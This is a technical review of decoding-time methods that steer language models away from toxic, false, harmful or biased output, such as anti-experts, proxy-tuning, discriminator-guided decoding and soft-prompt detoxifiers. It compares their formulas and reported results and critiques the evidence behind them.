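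This may not carry over to toxicity. A fact about Newton comes up in few contexts, but an insult can appear in almost any sentence, so it is hard to say where a toxic assistant's predictions should be flat. The developer doesn't have to decide this when using a matched expert.

### Steering a model from outside

DExperts needs the base model's output but not its weights, so it can steer a model available only through an API. Liu and colleagues tried this on GPT-3 Ada, for which OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the 100 likeliest tokens at each step. They added the offset from their GPT-2 Large expert and anti-expert to those 100 and sampled from the result. Toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111, and average maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293. These figures are close to those for GPT-2 itself, so the expert and anti-expert do not have to derive from the model they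 steer.

Ada was the smallest GPT-3 model that OpenAI sold, so the experiment is a better test of limited access than of steering a much larger model. The GPT-2 results are more informative about size, because the pair of Small models steered GPT-2 Large, which has about six times as many parameters as either, and reduced toxicity slightly more than the pair of Large models did.

### Avoiding one character without naming a better one

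DExperts can control other attributes too, and a test on sentiment showed a weakness of using an anti-expert alone. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one model on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, with just under 5,000 reviews for each. The prompts were the openings of sentences from ordinary web pages, sorted by the sentiment of 25 continuations that GPT-2 Large wrote for each. All 25 were negative for the 2,500 negative prompts, and 12 or 13 were positive for the 5,000 neutral prompts. The task was to continue every prompt positively, and a classifier trained on film reviews from the same collection classified the results.

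| | Positive continuations, neutral prompts | Positive continuations, negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50.02% | 0.00% | 29.28 |
| Negative anti-expert alone, α = 2 | 60.72% | 4.43% | 46.00 |
| Positive expert writing by itself | 79.83% | 43.80% | 64.32 |
| Expert and anti-expert, α = 3.2 | 94.46% | 36.42% | 45.83 |

When the prompt was hostile and the aim was positive text, the anti-expert alone produced a positive continuation 4.43% of the time, compared with 36.42% for the expert and anti-expert together. The pair used a higher contrast strength, which may account for part of the gap. But the pair also did better when the prompts were strongly positive and the aim was negative text. In that case, 94% of continuations stayed positive with the anti-expert alone, compared with 36% with the pair.

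Liu and colleagues concluded that avoiding negative sentiment gives too little guidance towards positive sentiment. This may be because, with no expert, the offset is α(z − z⁻), where z and z⁻ are the logits of the base model and the anti-expert. After a hostile prompt, both models predict hostile words, so the offset is small. Suppose the base model gives "dreadful" a logit of 3 and "wonderful" a logit of 0, while the anti-expert gives them 3.5 and 0. At α = 2, the steered logits are 2 and 0, and "dreadful" is still about seven times as likely as "wonderful". Adding an expert with logits of 1.5 and 2 would change the steered logits to −1 and 4, making "wonderful" about 150 times as likely as "dreadful".

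The anti-expert is therefore weakest where the base model already behaves like the unwanted character, which is also where steering matters most. Toxicity is easier to steer away from, since most continuations of a sentence are harmless and almost any move away from abuse is an improvement. Moving away from gloom can just as easily produce bland or irrelevant text as cheerful text. The same applies to an anti-persona without a positive prompt, because it uses the same formula.

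The expert alone did even better than the pair on the hostile prompts, at 43.80%. However, it tended to turn every subject towards films, which helps explain its high perplexity. The anti-expert had the same tendency, so contrasting the two removed much of the film content and kept most of the positive tone.

### Proxy-tuning

Liu and colleagues returned to the formula in 2024 and used it to imitate fine-tuning on a model too large, or too closely guarded, to fine-tune directly. Proxy-tuning computes

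softmax( z + z⁺ − z⁻ )

which is the DExperts formula with α = 1. Here z⁺ and z⁻ come from the small model after and before tuning.

Using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 pair, the method closed 91.1% of the gap between the 13-billion-parameter model and its chat version. At 70 billion parameters, it closed an average of 88% of the gap across five tests, but the results were uneven.

| | Untuned 70B | 7B chat (the expert) | Proxy-tuned 70B | 70B chat |
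|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic responses (ToxiGen) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| Correct multiple-choice answers (TruthfulQA) | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| Correct answers to arithmetic problems | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |

On arithmetic, proxy-tuning closed only about half of the gap. On open-ended questions from TruthfulQA, it outperformed the directly tuned model, mostly because more of its answers were true (92.3% against 85.8%). Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning can damage a model's earlier knowledge, and that steering the model from outside may preserve it. The directly tuned model did better on the multiple-choice version, so this explanation is still tentative and worth testing further.

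The large drop in toxicity comes mostly from the expert. Each ToxiGen prompt lists hateful statements about a group, and the model should decline to add another. The small chat model already declined every time, and proxy-tuning carried its refusals over to the large model. Similarly, the tokens that gained the most probability on TruthfulQA appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth", which correct the question before answering it.

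Proxy-tuning therefore works differently from subtracting a toxic anti-expert, although Liu and colleagues use the same word for both. Its anti-expert is an ordinary untuned model with no special training on unwanted text. Subtracting it from the small chat model removes what the two share, including their limited knowledge, and leaves mainly the effect of the tuning. The expert must already have the wanted behaviour. The results show that the effects of tuning a small model can transfer to one ten times its size, but they provide little evidence about whether subtracting a model of bad behaviour helps to avoid that behaviour.

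The method also leaves out truncation, which protects against nonsense but limits how much the expert can change the large model's output. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on solutions to arithmetic problems that put the final answer after four hash signs. The large models had no training on this format, but more than 99.7% of their proxy-tuned solutions followed it. Truncation would probably have ruled out the hash signs as too unlikely.

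### Anti-experts for chat models

Recent anti-experts mostly target false answers and compliance with harmful requests, which are more pressing problems in a chat model than insults. In *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately make a model that gets facts wrong, then subtract its predictions from those of an ordinary chat model. They report that with this method, Llama-2-7B-chat matched ChatGPT on TruthfulQA and Mistral-7B-Instruct matched GPT-4.

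Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DHI*, object that an anti-expert trained on particular errors mostly reproduces those errors, so the subtraction misses others. They therefore train the anti-expert away from the truth without specifying a replacement, which leaves it free to produce any plausible falsehood. They took 9,196 questions, expanded each correct answer into a full sentence, and marked the words that carried the fact. Training penalises the model for predicting the marked words and rewards it for predicting the rest of the sentence normally. They also stop later words in the training sentence from drawing on the marked ones, so that the penalty doesn't spoil the rest of the sentence.

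Guo and colleagues steer Llama-2-7B-chat by applying truncation and then subtracting the anti-expert's logits. TruthfulQA has three multiple-choice scores, and the table shows two of them and the average of all three.

| | Best answer rated above every false one | Share of probability on true answers | Average of three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, unsteered | 37.6 | 54.6 | 40.1 |
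| Anti-expert trained on set errors (Zhang and colleagues' method) | 40.5 | 69.7 | 50.5 |
| Anti-expert trained away from the truth (DHI) | 41.9 | 72.6 | 53.2 |

The average rose by 13.1 points, but the model ranked the best answer first only 4.3 points more often. Most of the gain came from shifting probability towards true answers in general, which often didn't change the top-ranked answer.

It is also unclear how much the anti-expert's falsehoods contributed. Guo and colleagues varied the penalty on true words. The average was 53.2 at the best setting and 50.4 when the penalty was so strong that the anti-expert began to produce nonsense. With no penalty, the average was still 49.8, so about three-quarters of the gain did not depend on training the anti-expert to be wrong. This is probably because they built it from the untuned Llama-2-7B, so subtracting it from the chat version amplifies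 the effects of chat training, much as proxy-tuning transfers them. Similarly, a prompt of random words produced most of ROSE's gain on one model.

The anti-expert still has to differ from the base model in the right way. Guo and colleagues also subtracted the 7-billion-parameter chat model from the 70-billion-parameter one, reasoning that the smaller model makes more mistakes. The average score was 42.2, the same as the larger model scored without steering.

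SafeInfer applies the idea to harmful requests. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes how the method fine-tunes a model on harmful questions paired with harmful answers, then uses it as a negative guide for a safety-trained model such as Llama-2-7B-chat. Asked a dangerous question, the harmful model is more likely to begin with "Sure" than with "Sorry". Lowering the probability of "Sure" at the first step could change the whole reply, because the rest must follow from the opening word. The method is meant to correct such tendencies while changing the chat model's other behaviour as little as possible.

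All of these experiments used open-weight models, and most used Llama 2, released in 2023. Stronger chat models make fewer of the errors that an anti-expert penalises, so they may gain less from one.

### Using a toxic model to clean training text

An anti-expert can also be used before a model is deployed. In April 2026, *Detoxification for LLM* proposed rewriting toxic training data with the help of a small toxic model, then training other models on the cleaned text. To make the toxic model, the paper fine-tuned the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on a collection of hate speech. It then prompted the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to rewrite the same collection without the abuse, and used the toxic model to steer the rewriting.

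Rewriting is harder to steer than free continuation, because the result has to keep the original meaning. In an early trial with DExperts, Liu and colleagues turned a complaint about rude staff at a restaurant with good food into "A very nice restaurant". Soft contrastive decoding, the method in *Detoxification for LLM*, tries to avoid this by intervening only as much as each token seems to require. At every step it measures the distance δ between the two models' predictions and computes

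strength = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

The strength is 0 when the models agree, 0.41 when δ is 1, and close to 1 when they differ greatly. The number of tokens to penalise is the strength times the vocabulary size, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of half the vocabulary. The method selects the tokens that the toxic model favours most relative to the base model. It then lowers each selected token's base logit by the strength times the absolute value of the toxic model's logit for that token. All other logits are unchanged, so, like self-debiasing, the method never raises or lowers an unrelated word relative to other acceptable words.

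Using the absolute value is a strange choice because a token is penalized as much when the toxic model's logit for it is −5 as when it is 5. Adding a constant to all of the toxic model's logits would also change the penalties, even though the model's probabilities would stay the same.

To test the cleaned text, the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on 640 samples of it and had the model continue ToxiGen prompts without steering. The toxicity probability was 0.54 for the original model and 0.48 after training on text that Qwen had rewritten from the prompt alone. Adding soft contrastive decoding lowered it to 0.26. For prompts about disabled people, a group missing from the toxic model's training data, the figures were 0.40, 0.38 and 0.29. The full pipeline, which also generates many versions of each text and picks the best by toxicity and similarity to the original, reached 0.18 on groups that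 were in that training data. The abstract reports an improvement from 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the score of a rival method from *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025), not of the original model.

*Detoxification for LLM* also reports less favourable results. Llama-2-7B had a toxicity probability of 0.15 when trained on text cleaned by ordinary subtraction with truncation, lower than with any of five versions of the soft method (0.16 to 0.20). The soft method did better on Falcon-7B, and on OPT-6.7B it matched or slightly beat ordinary subtraction. The size of the rewriting model mattered more than the choice of method. Steering clearly helped the 3-billion-parameter Qwen but had almost no effect on the 7-billion-parameter version, which already rewrote well from the prompt alone. This limits the claim that a small anti-expert can steer a large model, at least when the large model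 can follow an instruction to avoid the unwanted behaviour.

Removing offensive words from a text also doesn't always remove its prejudice. One of the rewritten texts in the paper contains no slurs, but its narrator still feels uneasy whenever a Black man enters the bookshop.

### The shared vocabulary

The subtraction requires the models to share a vocabulary. If token 5,000 is "table" in one model and "ing" in another, subtracting one logit from the other is meaningless. The models may also split a word differently, and then they are predicting different pieces of text. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, lists the same requirement for adding a small pair's offset to a larger model.

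Lu and colleagues describe a stricter requirement, that DExperts needs a new toxic model for every different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) or architecture. However, combining the models' logits only requires a shared tokenizer. GPT-2 could steer GPT-3 because OpenAI used the same vocabulary for both. Model families often have their own vocabularies, though, so a developer who changes families usually has to train the anti-expert again. An anti-persona avoids this problem because the base model supplies both sets of logits.

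One way around the requirement is to restrict the output to tokens that both vocabularies contain. Liu and colleagues used models based on Llama 2 to steer GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about recent news, where only the letters A to D mattered. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the small expert scored only 37.2% by itself. GPT-3.5's API returned just five log-probabilities per step and could not continue a partly written answer, so Liu and colleagues couldn't steer longer replies.

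A more general solution is to work with bytes, the units in which computers store text, because the 256 possible byte values are the same for every model. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) converts each model's next-token predictions into next-byte predictions and combines those. The paper tested this by proxy-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with a pair of 1-billion-parameter models from a different family, OLMo 2. The result consistently outperformed both the untuned Llama and the small tuned model.

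Using the anti-expert to produce training text removes the requirement, since any model can train on text. Lu and colleagues used a toxic GPT-2 XL to generate detoxifying text and fine-tuned OPT, Falcon and Llama 2 on it, and the cleaned data in *Detoxification for LLM* works the same way. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the developer can no longer adjust the contrast strength for each request or switch the steering off.

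## The case for a discriminator that scores each next token

An anti-expert trained on toxic comments learns much more than toxicity, including the slang of online commenters, and DExperts needs a second trained model to cancel the rest. A discriminator avoids this problem because it can ignore whatever toxic and harmless texts have in common. Training a classifier to detect toxicity also seems more direct than training a model to write abuse. The classifier can learn from any labelled texts, even when their fault isn't typical of any recognisable kind of writer.

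### The shared formula

Suppose the developer wants text with an attribute a, such as being non-toxic. The probability that a given token comes next and that the finished text has the attribute equals both of these products:

P(token | context) × P(a | context, token)

P(a | context) × P(token | context, a)

Dividing both by P(a | context), which is the same for every token, gives Bayes' rule:

P(token | context, a) ∝ P(token | context) × P(a | context, token)

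The base model supplies the first factor on the right and the discriminator the second. In the earlier example, the base model gave "thanked" and "insulted" 42% each and "walked" 16%. If a discriminator estimates the chance of a non-toxic text at 95% with "thanked", 10% with "insulted" and 90% with "walked", multiplying the two factors and rescaling gives 69%, 7% and 24%.

The second factor depends on the finished text, which doesn't exist yet. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) writes this factor as a sum over every possible continuation, with the classifier's score for each weighted by its probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 continuations of 20 tokens, so every practical method has to estimate the sum.

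### PPLM: changing the hidden states

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, attached a small classifier to GPT-2's hidden states, the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads. The classifier could be a single layer with about 1,000 parameters. Each new token takes three steps:

1. The model processes the text so far, and the classifier estimates the probability of the attribute.
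2. The program computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the hidden states would raise that probability fastest. It shifts the model's stored record of earlier tokens in that direction, usually three to ten times.
3. The model computes new next-token probabilities from the altered record, and the program draws a token.

When the attribute was negative sentiment, GPT-2 continued "The potato" by calling it "a pretty bad idea".

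Following the classifier's gradient too far produces what Dathathri and colleagues call "adversarial or fooling examples", which score well but read badly. PPLM therefore penalises large departures from the original predictions and mixes the original probabilities back in. PPLM is very slow, and it barely reduced toxicity when Liu and colleagues tested it, but researchers are still developing the idea. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) takes its gradients from a reward model, which scores how good a response is.

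### FUDGE: predicting how the text will turn out

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, do not change the hidden states, and they follow Bayes' rule more closely. Their classifier predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have the attribute. To train it, they cut each labelled text after every token and give every piece the label of the whole. "I hope you" can begin a kind message or a threat, so it appears with both labels, and the classifier learns how often each follows. During generation, the program multiplies the base probability of each of the 200 most likely tokens by the classifier's estimate for that token.

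A discriminator that scores each next token must be trained on unfinished text. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that a reward model trained only on finished texts may give arbitrary scores to unfinished ones. It could score every unfinished text at zero and still rank all the finished ones correctly, in which case it would give no guidance until the last token.

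A FUDGE classifier can favour a word for what it makes possible later. In one test, GPT-2 guided by FUDGE had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "fear". Seven syllables into the second line, "clear" would have rhymed but left the line two syllables short, so the model wrote "pretty clear" to reach the required ten. An anti-expert may also favour a word because of what toxic writers tend to say next, but it measures how much those writers favour the word, not how likely the text is to turn out toxic.

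The couplet test also used a rule that no character represents, so there was no obvious anti-persona to subtract. The second line had to have ten syllables in the right rhythm, rhyme with the first, and end a sentence. A program can check these requirements, so Yang and Klein could label 10 million texts written by GPT-2 without human help. They trained a separate classifier for each requirement and added the log-probabilities. On the first lines of the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a model fine-tuned for the task and 0% for both PPLM and unsteered GPT-2. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time because the checker was narrow.

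Computer security offers a more practical example. *SecCodePRM* (2026) scores unfinished code for vulnerabilities, with training labels from human experts or code-analysis tools. Prompting for a careless programmer and subtracting the result could miss vulnerabilities, because careful programmers write insecure code too, and it often looks like any other code.

### GeDi and its closeness to an expert and anti-expert

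An ordinary classifier has to process each candidate token separately, so FUDGE considers only 200. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) scores the whole vocabulary at once by using a language model as the classifier. This model is a 345-million-parameter GPT-2, fine-tuned on labelled texts that each begin with a control code for their class. It runs twice at every step, once with the wanted code and once with the unwanted one, to give probabilities P⁺ and P⁻ for every possible next token.

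Bayes' rule turns these into a score. If the two classes are equally common, the probability that a text belongs to the wanted class is

score = P⁺(text)^k / (P⁺(text)^k + P⁻(text)^k)

where "text" includes the candidate token. The exponent k is a learned number divided by the length of the text, which keeps long texts from producing extreme scores. Dividing the top and bottom by P⁺(text)^k gives

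score = 1 / (1 + (P⁻(text) / P⁺(text))^k)

The score therefore depends only on the ratio of the probabilities given by two language models, one of wanted text and one of unwanted text. That ratio is the product of the ratios for each token up to and including the candidate, and the candidate's own ratio is the P⁺/P⁻ that DExperts uses. GeDi raises the score to a power ω greater than 1, multiplies it by the base probability, and then removes some of the lowest-scoring tokens.

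Algebraically, GeDi is an expert and anti-expert that share one set of weights, plus a normalisation. As in the classifier form, the normalisation keeps GeDi from raising a token's probability much. It also makes the penalty depend on the earlier text. The table shows the penalty for a token ten times as likely under the unwanted code, relative to a token equally likely under both codes, with k = ω = 1.

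| Odds that the text so far is of the wanted class | Score of the neutral token | Score of the unwanted token | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 1% |
| Even | 0.500 | 0.091 | 82% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 90% |

DExperts at α = 1 would impose a 90% reduction in all three cases. When the text already looks toxic, GeDi's formula approaches the DExperts formula with a contrast strength of ωk. When the text looks clean, it does almost nothing, which protects harmless writing but could let through an insult that follows a long polite passage. Dividing by length makes such extreme odds rarer but also reduces the influence of each new token.

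GeDi cancels the traits its two opposing classes share, as an expert and anti-expert pair does. Krause and colleagues trained it on film reviews and used it to control the sentiment of stories that continued the openings of book chapters. Raters thought that 55% to 65% of the stories resembled film reviews when the trained model wrote them itself, but only 2% to 16% did when it guided GPT2-XL. The figure for unsteered GPT2-XL was 3%.

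Krause and colleagues trained some guides only to predict text and others to classify it as well, so these experiments also test whether classifying works better than imitating. On news topics, adding classification raised the share of texts on the requested topic from 61% to 74%. On sentiment, the guides trained only to predict text had a slightly stronger effect. The evidence for classifying text rather than imitating it is therefore mixed, and GeDi's guide still has to model toxic text to recognise it.

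### When there are few examples

A discriminator learns about an attribute mainly from its labels, and this caused a problem for FUDGE in Pei and colleagues' gender-bias test. They took test sentences from WinoBias, each with a pronoun that clearly referred to one of two people identified by occupation, and cut each sentence just before the pronoun. They trained FUDGE's discriminator, a 125-million-parameter OPT, on 792 other sentences, half of them stereotypical. The table shows how far the probability of a female pronoun was from 50%.

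| Method | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, unsteered | 0.201 |
| Prompt saying that the text has no gender stereotypes | 0.254 |
| FUDGE | 0.201 |
| PREADD, steering away from a prompt about gender stereotypes | 0.157 |

Pei and colleagues think that 792 examples were too few to teach the discriminator such a subtle attribute. PREADD could rely on what OPT-6.7B had already learned about stereotypes, while the discriminator was a much smaller model. FUDGE also had no chance to look ahead in this test, since the pronoun was the only word to choose. On toxicity, where FUDGE had far more labels, it did about as well as PREADD on random prompts. The WinoBias result is therefore a good reason to choose a prompt when labels are scarce, but it doesn't show that prompts are better in general.

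TRACE tries to reduce the need for labels by predicting how a text will continue separately from judging the result. Weng and colleagues first train a hidden Markov model to imitate the base model. This kind of text model is simple enough that a program can sum exactly over all its continuations. The classifier then only has to give each token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiply the weights together. Weng and colleagues report less toxicity than with GeDi or FUDGE, but they took the scores for those methods from earlier papers. The comparison is unreliable because their table gives unsteered GPT-2 an average maximum toxicity of 0.385, while Liu and colleagues measured 0.527.

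TRACE also learned to imitate 76 characters from about 300 questions and answers each, and a classifier rated its outputs above those from prompting for most characters. However, when Weng and colleagues asked for Thor's definition of freedom, the token weights reproduced his vocabulary, but the model wrote about Loki and Odin in the third person instead of answering in Thor's voice.

### Filtering by expected safety

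Most current discriminators of this kind assess a chat model's whole reply. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) train a small network on the model's hidden states to predict whether the finished reply will be safe. Their method draws a token from the base model, accepts it if the predicted probability of a safe reply is at least a threshold c, and otherwise draws again. If every candidate fails, it uses the one with the highest predicted probability. Like self-debiasing, the filter leaves acceptable tokens in their original proportions.

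This design allows a guarantee that subtraction lacks. If the predictions were perfect, the share of safe replies that the filter would alter could not exceed

c/(1 − c) × average of (1 − p)/p

where p is the base model's chance of answering a prompt safely, and the average covers prompts that led to safe replies. If p is 90% for every prompt and c is 0.2, the limit is 2.8%. Real predictions contain errors, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold with a separate collection of safe replies.

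The tests used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. In one comparison, the share of harmless replies rose from 84% to 93.5% on one set of prompts, from 76% to 93.5% on a second, and from 86% to 92.5% on a third. But the thresholds behind these results allowed the filter to alter up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe replies, respectively, so the guarantee meant little. Llama-3.1-8B also labelled the training data and graded the results, which probably favoured the method.

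*C-SafeGen* (2026) checks the text less often. A separate safety model examines it whenever the main model completes a claim, and the program can then go back and regenerate that part.

### Process reward models against bias

A process reward model scores each step of an answer instead of only the result. Researchers first used such models to check mathematical reasoning. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026) applies the idea to social bias, treating each word as a step. Its reward model is GPT-4o-mini, prompted without further training to rate each word from 0 to 1 for fairness and for fluency.

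Raheem compares three methods. In best-of-N, the judge chooses among several candidate words. In the sequential method, the judge explains what is wrong with a word and the model revises it, until the fairness score reaches 0.8 or the attempts run out. In the constitutional method, the model checks its own word against eight written principles. The main test had 100 English and 100 Urdu sentences, each with one word missing. The table shows average fairness in English.

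| Model | Unsteered | Best-of-N | Sequential | Constitutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.522 | 0.573 | 0.916 | 0.759 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.557 | 0.521 | 0.920 | 0.567 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.527 | 0.511 | 0.865 | 0.675 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.532 | 0.510 | 0.883 | 0.653 |

Best-of-N is the closest of the three to FUDGE, because the judge only scores words that the model has proposed. It helped GPT-4o-mini slightly in English and made the smaller models worse. Raheem found that the smaller models' candidates were often nearly identical, so the judge had little to choose from. The large gains came from criticism and revision, in which the model gets a reason and can propose something new, so those gains are weak evidence for scoring each next token.

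The sequential scores also come from the same judge that determined when to stop revising, and no human checked them. When GPT-4o-mini continued a sentence about nurses looking to a new lead surgeon, the judge gave 0.30 to the version with "him" and 1.00 to the one with "her". A model that always wrote "her" would score very well with this judge but get the worst possible score on Pei and colleagues' test, where the ideal is an even split.

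Longer text was harder. Over 20-word continuations of ten prompts, the sequential and constitutional methods raised GPT-4o-mini's fairness from 0.46 to about 0.65. The smaller models lost much of their fluency, probably because interrupting them at every word made it hard for them to write coherent sentences.

To Raheem's knowledge, this is the first use of a process reward model against social bias, but Hall, Subbiah and colleagues had already trained one in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025). They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama on 255,000 reasoning steps that GPT-4o-mini had labelled as biased or unbiased. On a sample of 100 steps, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched human labels 75% of the time, while humans matched each other 88% of the time.

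Hall and colleagues let a model write several complete chains of reasoning, score every step, and give the fairer chains more weight in a vote on the answer, instead of steering individual tokens. On the task of predicting whether defendants would reoffend, this reduced the gap in false positives between Black and white defendants by 25% to 75% without reducing accuracy. Judging finished reasoning avoids having to guess how a sentence will end but leaves the biased reasoning in the text, so the method suits decisions better than prose that people will read.

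## A middle position: training the unwanted character inside the same model

Developers can train the unwanted character on real examples without building a second model. They train a soft prompt (a short sequence of vectors) on toxic comments, much as they would train an anti-expert, and then run it on the base model's own weights, as they would an anti-persona. Researchers who use this method do not think developers have to choose between a written prompt and a separate model. They accept that examples convey more than a description does, but they think a soft prompt is enough to capture what the examples convey.

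### DetoxiGen step by step

*Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called DetoxiGen. A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, and DetoxiGen adds a soft prompt of 100 extra vectors, called virtual tokens. Niu and colleagues trained only these vectors, adjusting them so that the model better predicted about 160,000 toxic comments from the Jigsaw competition, which Liu and colleagues also used as a source for DExperts. They used no harmless comments. With the virtual tokens, the model writes like a toxic commenter. Niu and colleagues call this version the detoxifier and the base model without the tokens the generator.

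Each new token takes four steps:

1. The generator and the detoxifier process the same text and compute the next-token probabilities P and P⁻.
2. The program keeps the generator's likeliest tokens, just enough to cover 90% of the probability.
3. For each remaining token it computes P + α(P − P⁻), with α = 5.
4. It sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1, rescales them to sum to one, and draws a token.

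DExperts subtracts logits, but Niu and colleagues found in early trials that subtracting probabilities worked better. The difference is large in the three-token example used earlier.

| | "thanked" | "insulted" | "walked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability P | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Detoxifier's probability P⁻ | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| 6P − 5P⁻ | 2.00 | −1.40 | 0.40 |
| After clipping | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
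| Steered probability, DetoxiGen | 71% | 0% | 29% |
| Steered probability, expert-free logit formula at α = 2 | 94% | 2% | 5% |

The logit formula nearly eliminates "walked", a harmless word, while DetoxiGen makes it more likely. DetoxiGen also bans "insulted". At α = 5, its result is negative whenever the detoxifier's probability for a word, P⁻, is more than 1.2 times P, so a small difference is enough to make the word impossible at that step. The logit formula at α = 2 would reduce the probability of a word at that threshold by about 31% before rescaling.

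DetoxiGen is milder than the logit formula when raising a token's probability. Before rescaling, it can multiply the probability by at most six, however unlikely the token is under the detoxifier, while the logit formula has no such limit.

### Against an anti-expert without an expert

The closest comparison is the version of DExperts that uses only a toxic anti-expert, with the base model in place of the expert. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned that anti-expert from GPT-2 Large, which DetoxiGen also uses. Both tests used 10,000 non-toxic prompts and measured perplexity with GPT2-XL. The last column shows the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by the length of the text, which falls when continuations are repetitive.

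| | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Anti-expert alone | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| Expert and anti-expert, both Large | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| DetoxiGen | 0.254 | 0.115 | 27.5 | 0.86 |

DetoxiGen did better than the lone anti-expert on every measure, and it also beat the full DExperts pair without needing harmless comments. Liu and colleagues attributed the lone anti-expert's poor fluency to a less effective contrast with the base model. A soft prompt may produce a cleaner contrast because it leaves the weights unchanged, which keeps the detoxifier closer to the model it steers.

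But the methods differ in more than the soft prompt. DetoxiGen subtracts probabilities, and the example above suggests that this alone could account for much of the gain in fluency. Niu and colleagues also chose α for DetoxiGen by testing nine values, whereas Liu and colleagues gave the lone anti-expert the strength they had picked for the full pair. A fairer experiment would apply the same subtraction rule to a soft-prompted model and a fine-tuned copy, and tune the strength for each.

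The toxicity scores may not be on the same scale either. Niu and colleagues' figures for the older methods are identical to those Liu and colleagues published in 2021. When Niu and colleagues tested different model sizes themselves, unsteered GPT-2 Large had an average maximum toxicity of 0.499 and a toxicity probability of 0.400, well below the probability of 0.520 in the table. Measured from 0.499, DetoxiGen still cut average maximum toxicity by 49%, against 33% for the lone anti-expert, so its advantage in strength is probably real but smaller than it appears in the table.

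### Pairing models of different sizes

A soft prompt trained for one model can also steer another that shares its vocabulary. Niu and colleagues tried every combination of four sizes of GPT-2, with α fixed at 5. Each cell shows average maximum toxicity, then perplexity.

| Generator | No detoxifier | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.511 / 49.9 | 0.264 / 60.5 | 0.306 / 76.8 | 0.318 / 82.9 | 0.330 / 91.0 |
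| Medium | 0.514 / 36.9 | 0.338 / 38.4 | 0.280 / 39.7 | 0.313 / 51.0 | 0.331 / 58.6 |
| Large | 0.499 / 25.1 | 0.340 / 25.8 | 0.322 / 27.6 | 0.254 / 27.5 | 0.314 / 37.1 |
| XL | 0.508 / 18.2 | 0.352 / 18.5 | 0.339 / 18.8 | 0.313 / 19.8 | 0.278 / 19.8 |

Every generator was least toxic when the detoxifier ran on the same model. The same held for Llama 2, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.241 for toxicity with itself as the detoxifier and 0.287 with the 70-billion-parameter model. Niu and colleagues suggest that two sets of predictions from the same weights are more compatible. But they chose α using same-model pairs, which gave those pairs an advantage.

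They also write, incorrectly, that same-model pairs had the best perplexity in each row. GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL were all most fluent with the Small detoxifier, and Llama-2-7B was most fluent with the 70-billion-parameter one, by a small margin.

### Why small anti-experts worked for DExperts

These results seem to conflict with DExperts, in which a pair of Small models steered GPT-2 Large slightly better than a pair of Large ones (0.302 against 0.314). The most likely explanation is that DExperts had a matched expert, though neither paper tested this.

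Suppose that training on toxic comments adds roughly the same offset t to the logits of any model. A small anti-expert's logits are then z_small + t. Subtracting them directly from a large base model gives

z_large − (z_small + t) = (z_large − z_small) − t

The term in brackets is the difference between a large model and a small one, and it has nothing to do with toxicity. With an expert of the same size, the small model's ordinary predictions cancel:

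z_small − (z_small + t) = −t

For example, a large model might give an insult a 60% probability of being the next word, based on the context of a long sentence. A small model that fails to use that context gives the insult 10%, and its toxic version gives it 40%. Directly subtracting the toxic model's prediction from the large model's rewards the insult, because 40% is less than 60%. Comparing the matched pair of small models penalises the insult, because its probability rises from 10% to 40% in the toxic version.

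The perplexities in the table fit this account. When the detoxifier is larger than the generator, the leftover term penalises words that a better model would choose, and GPT-2 Small's perplexity rises to 91.0 with the XL detoxifier. The leftover term favours those words when the detoxifier is smaller, and fluency declines little. Proxy-tuning also fits, because Liu and colleagues steered a 70-billion-parameter model with a matched pair of models one-tenth its size.

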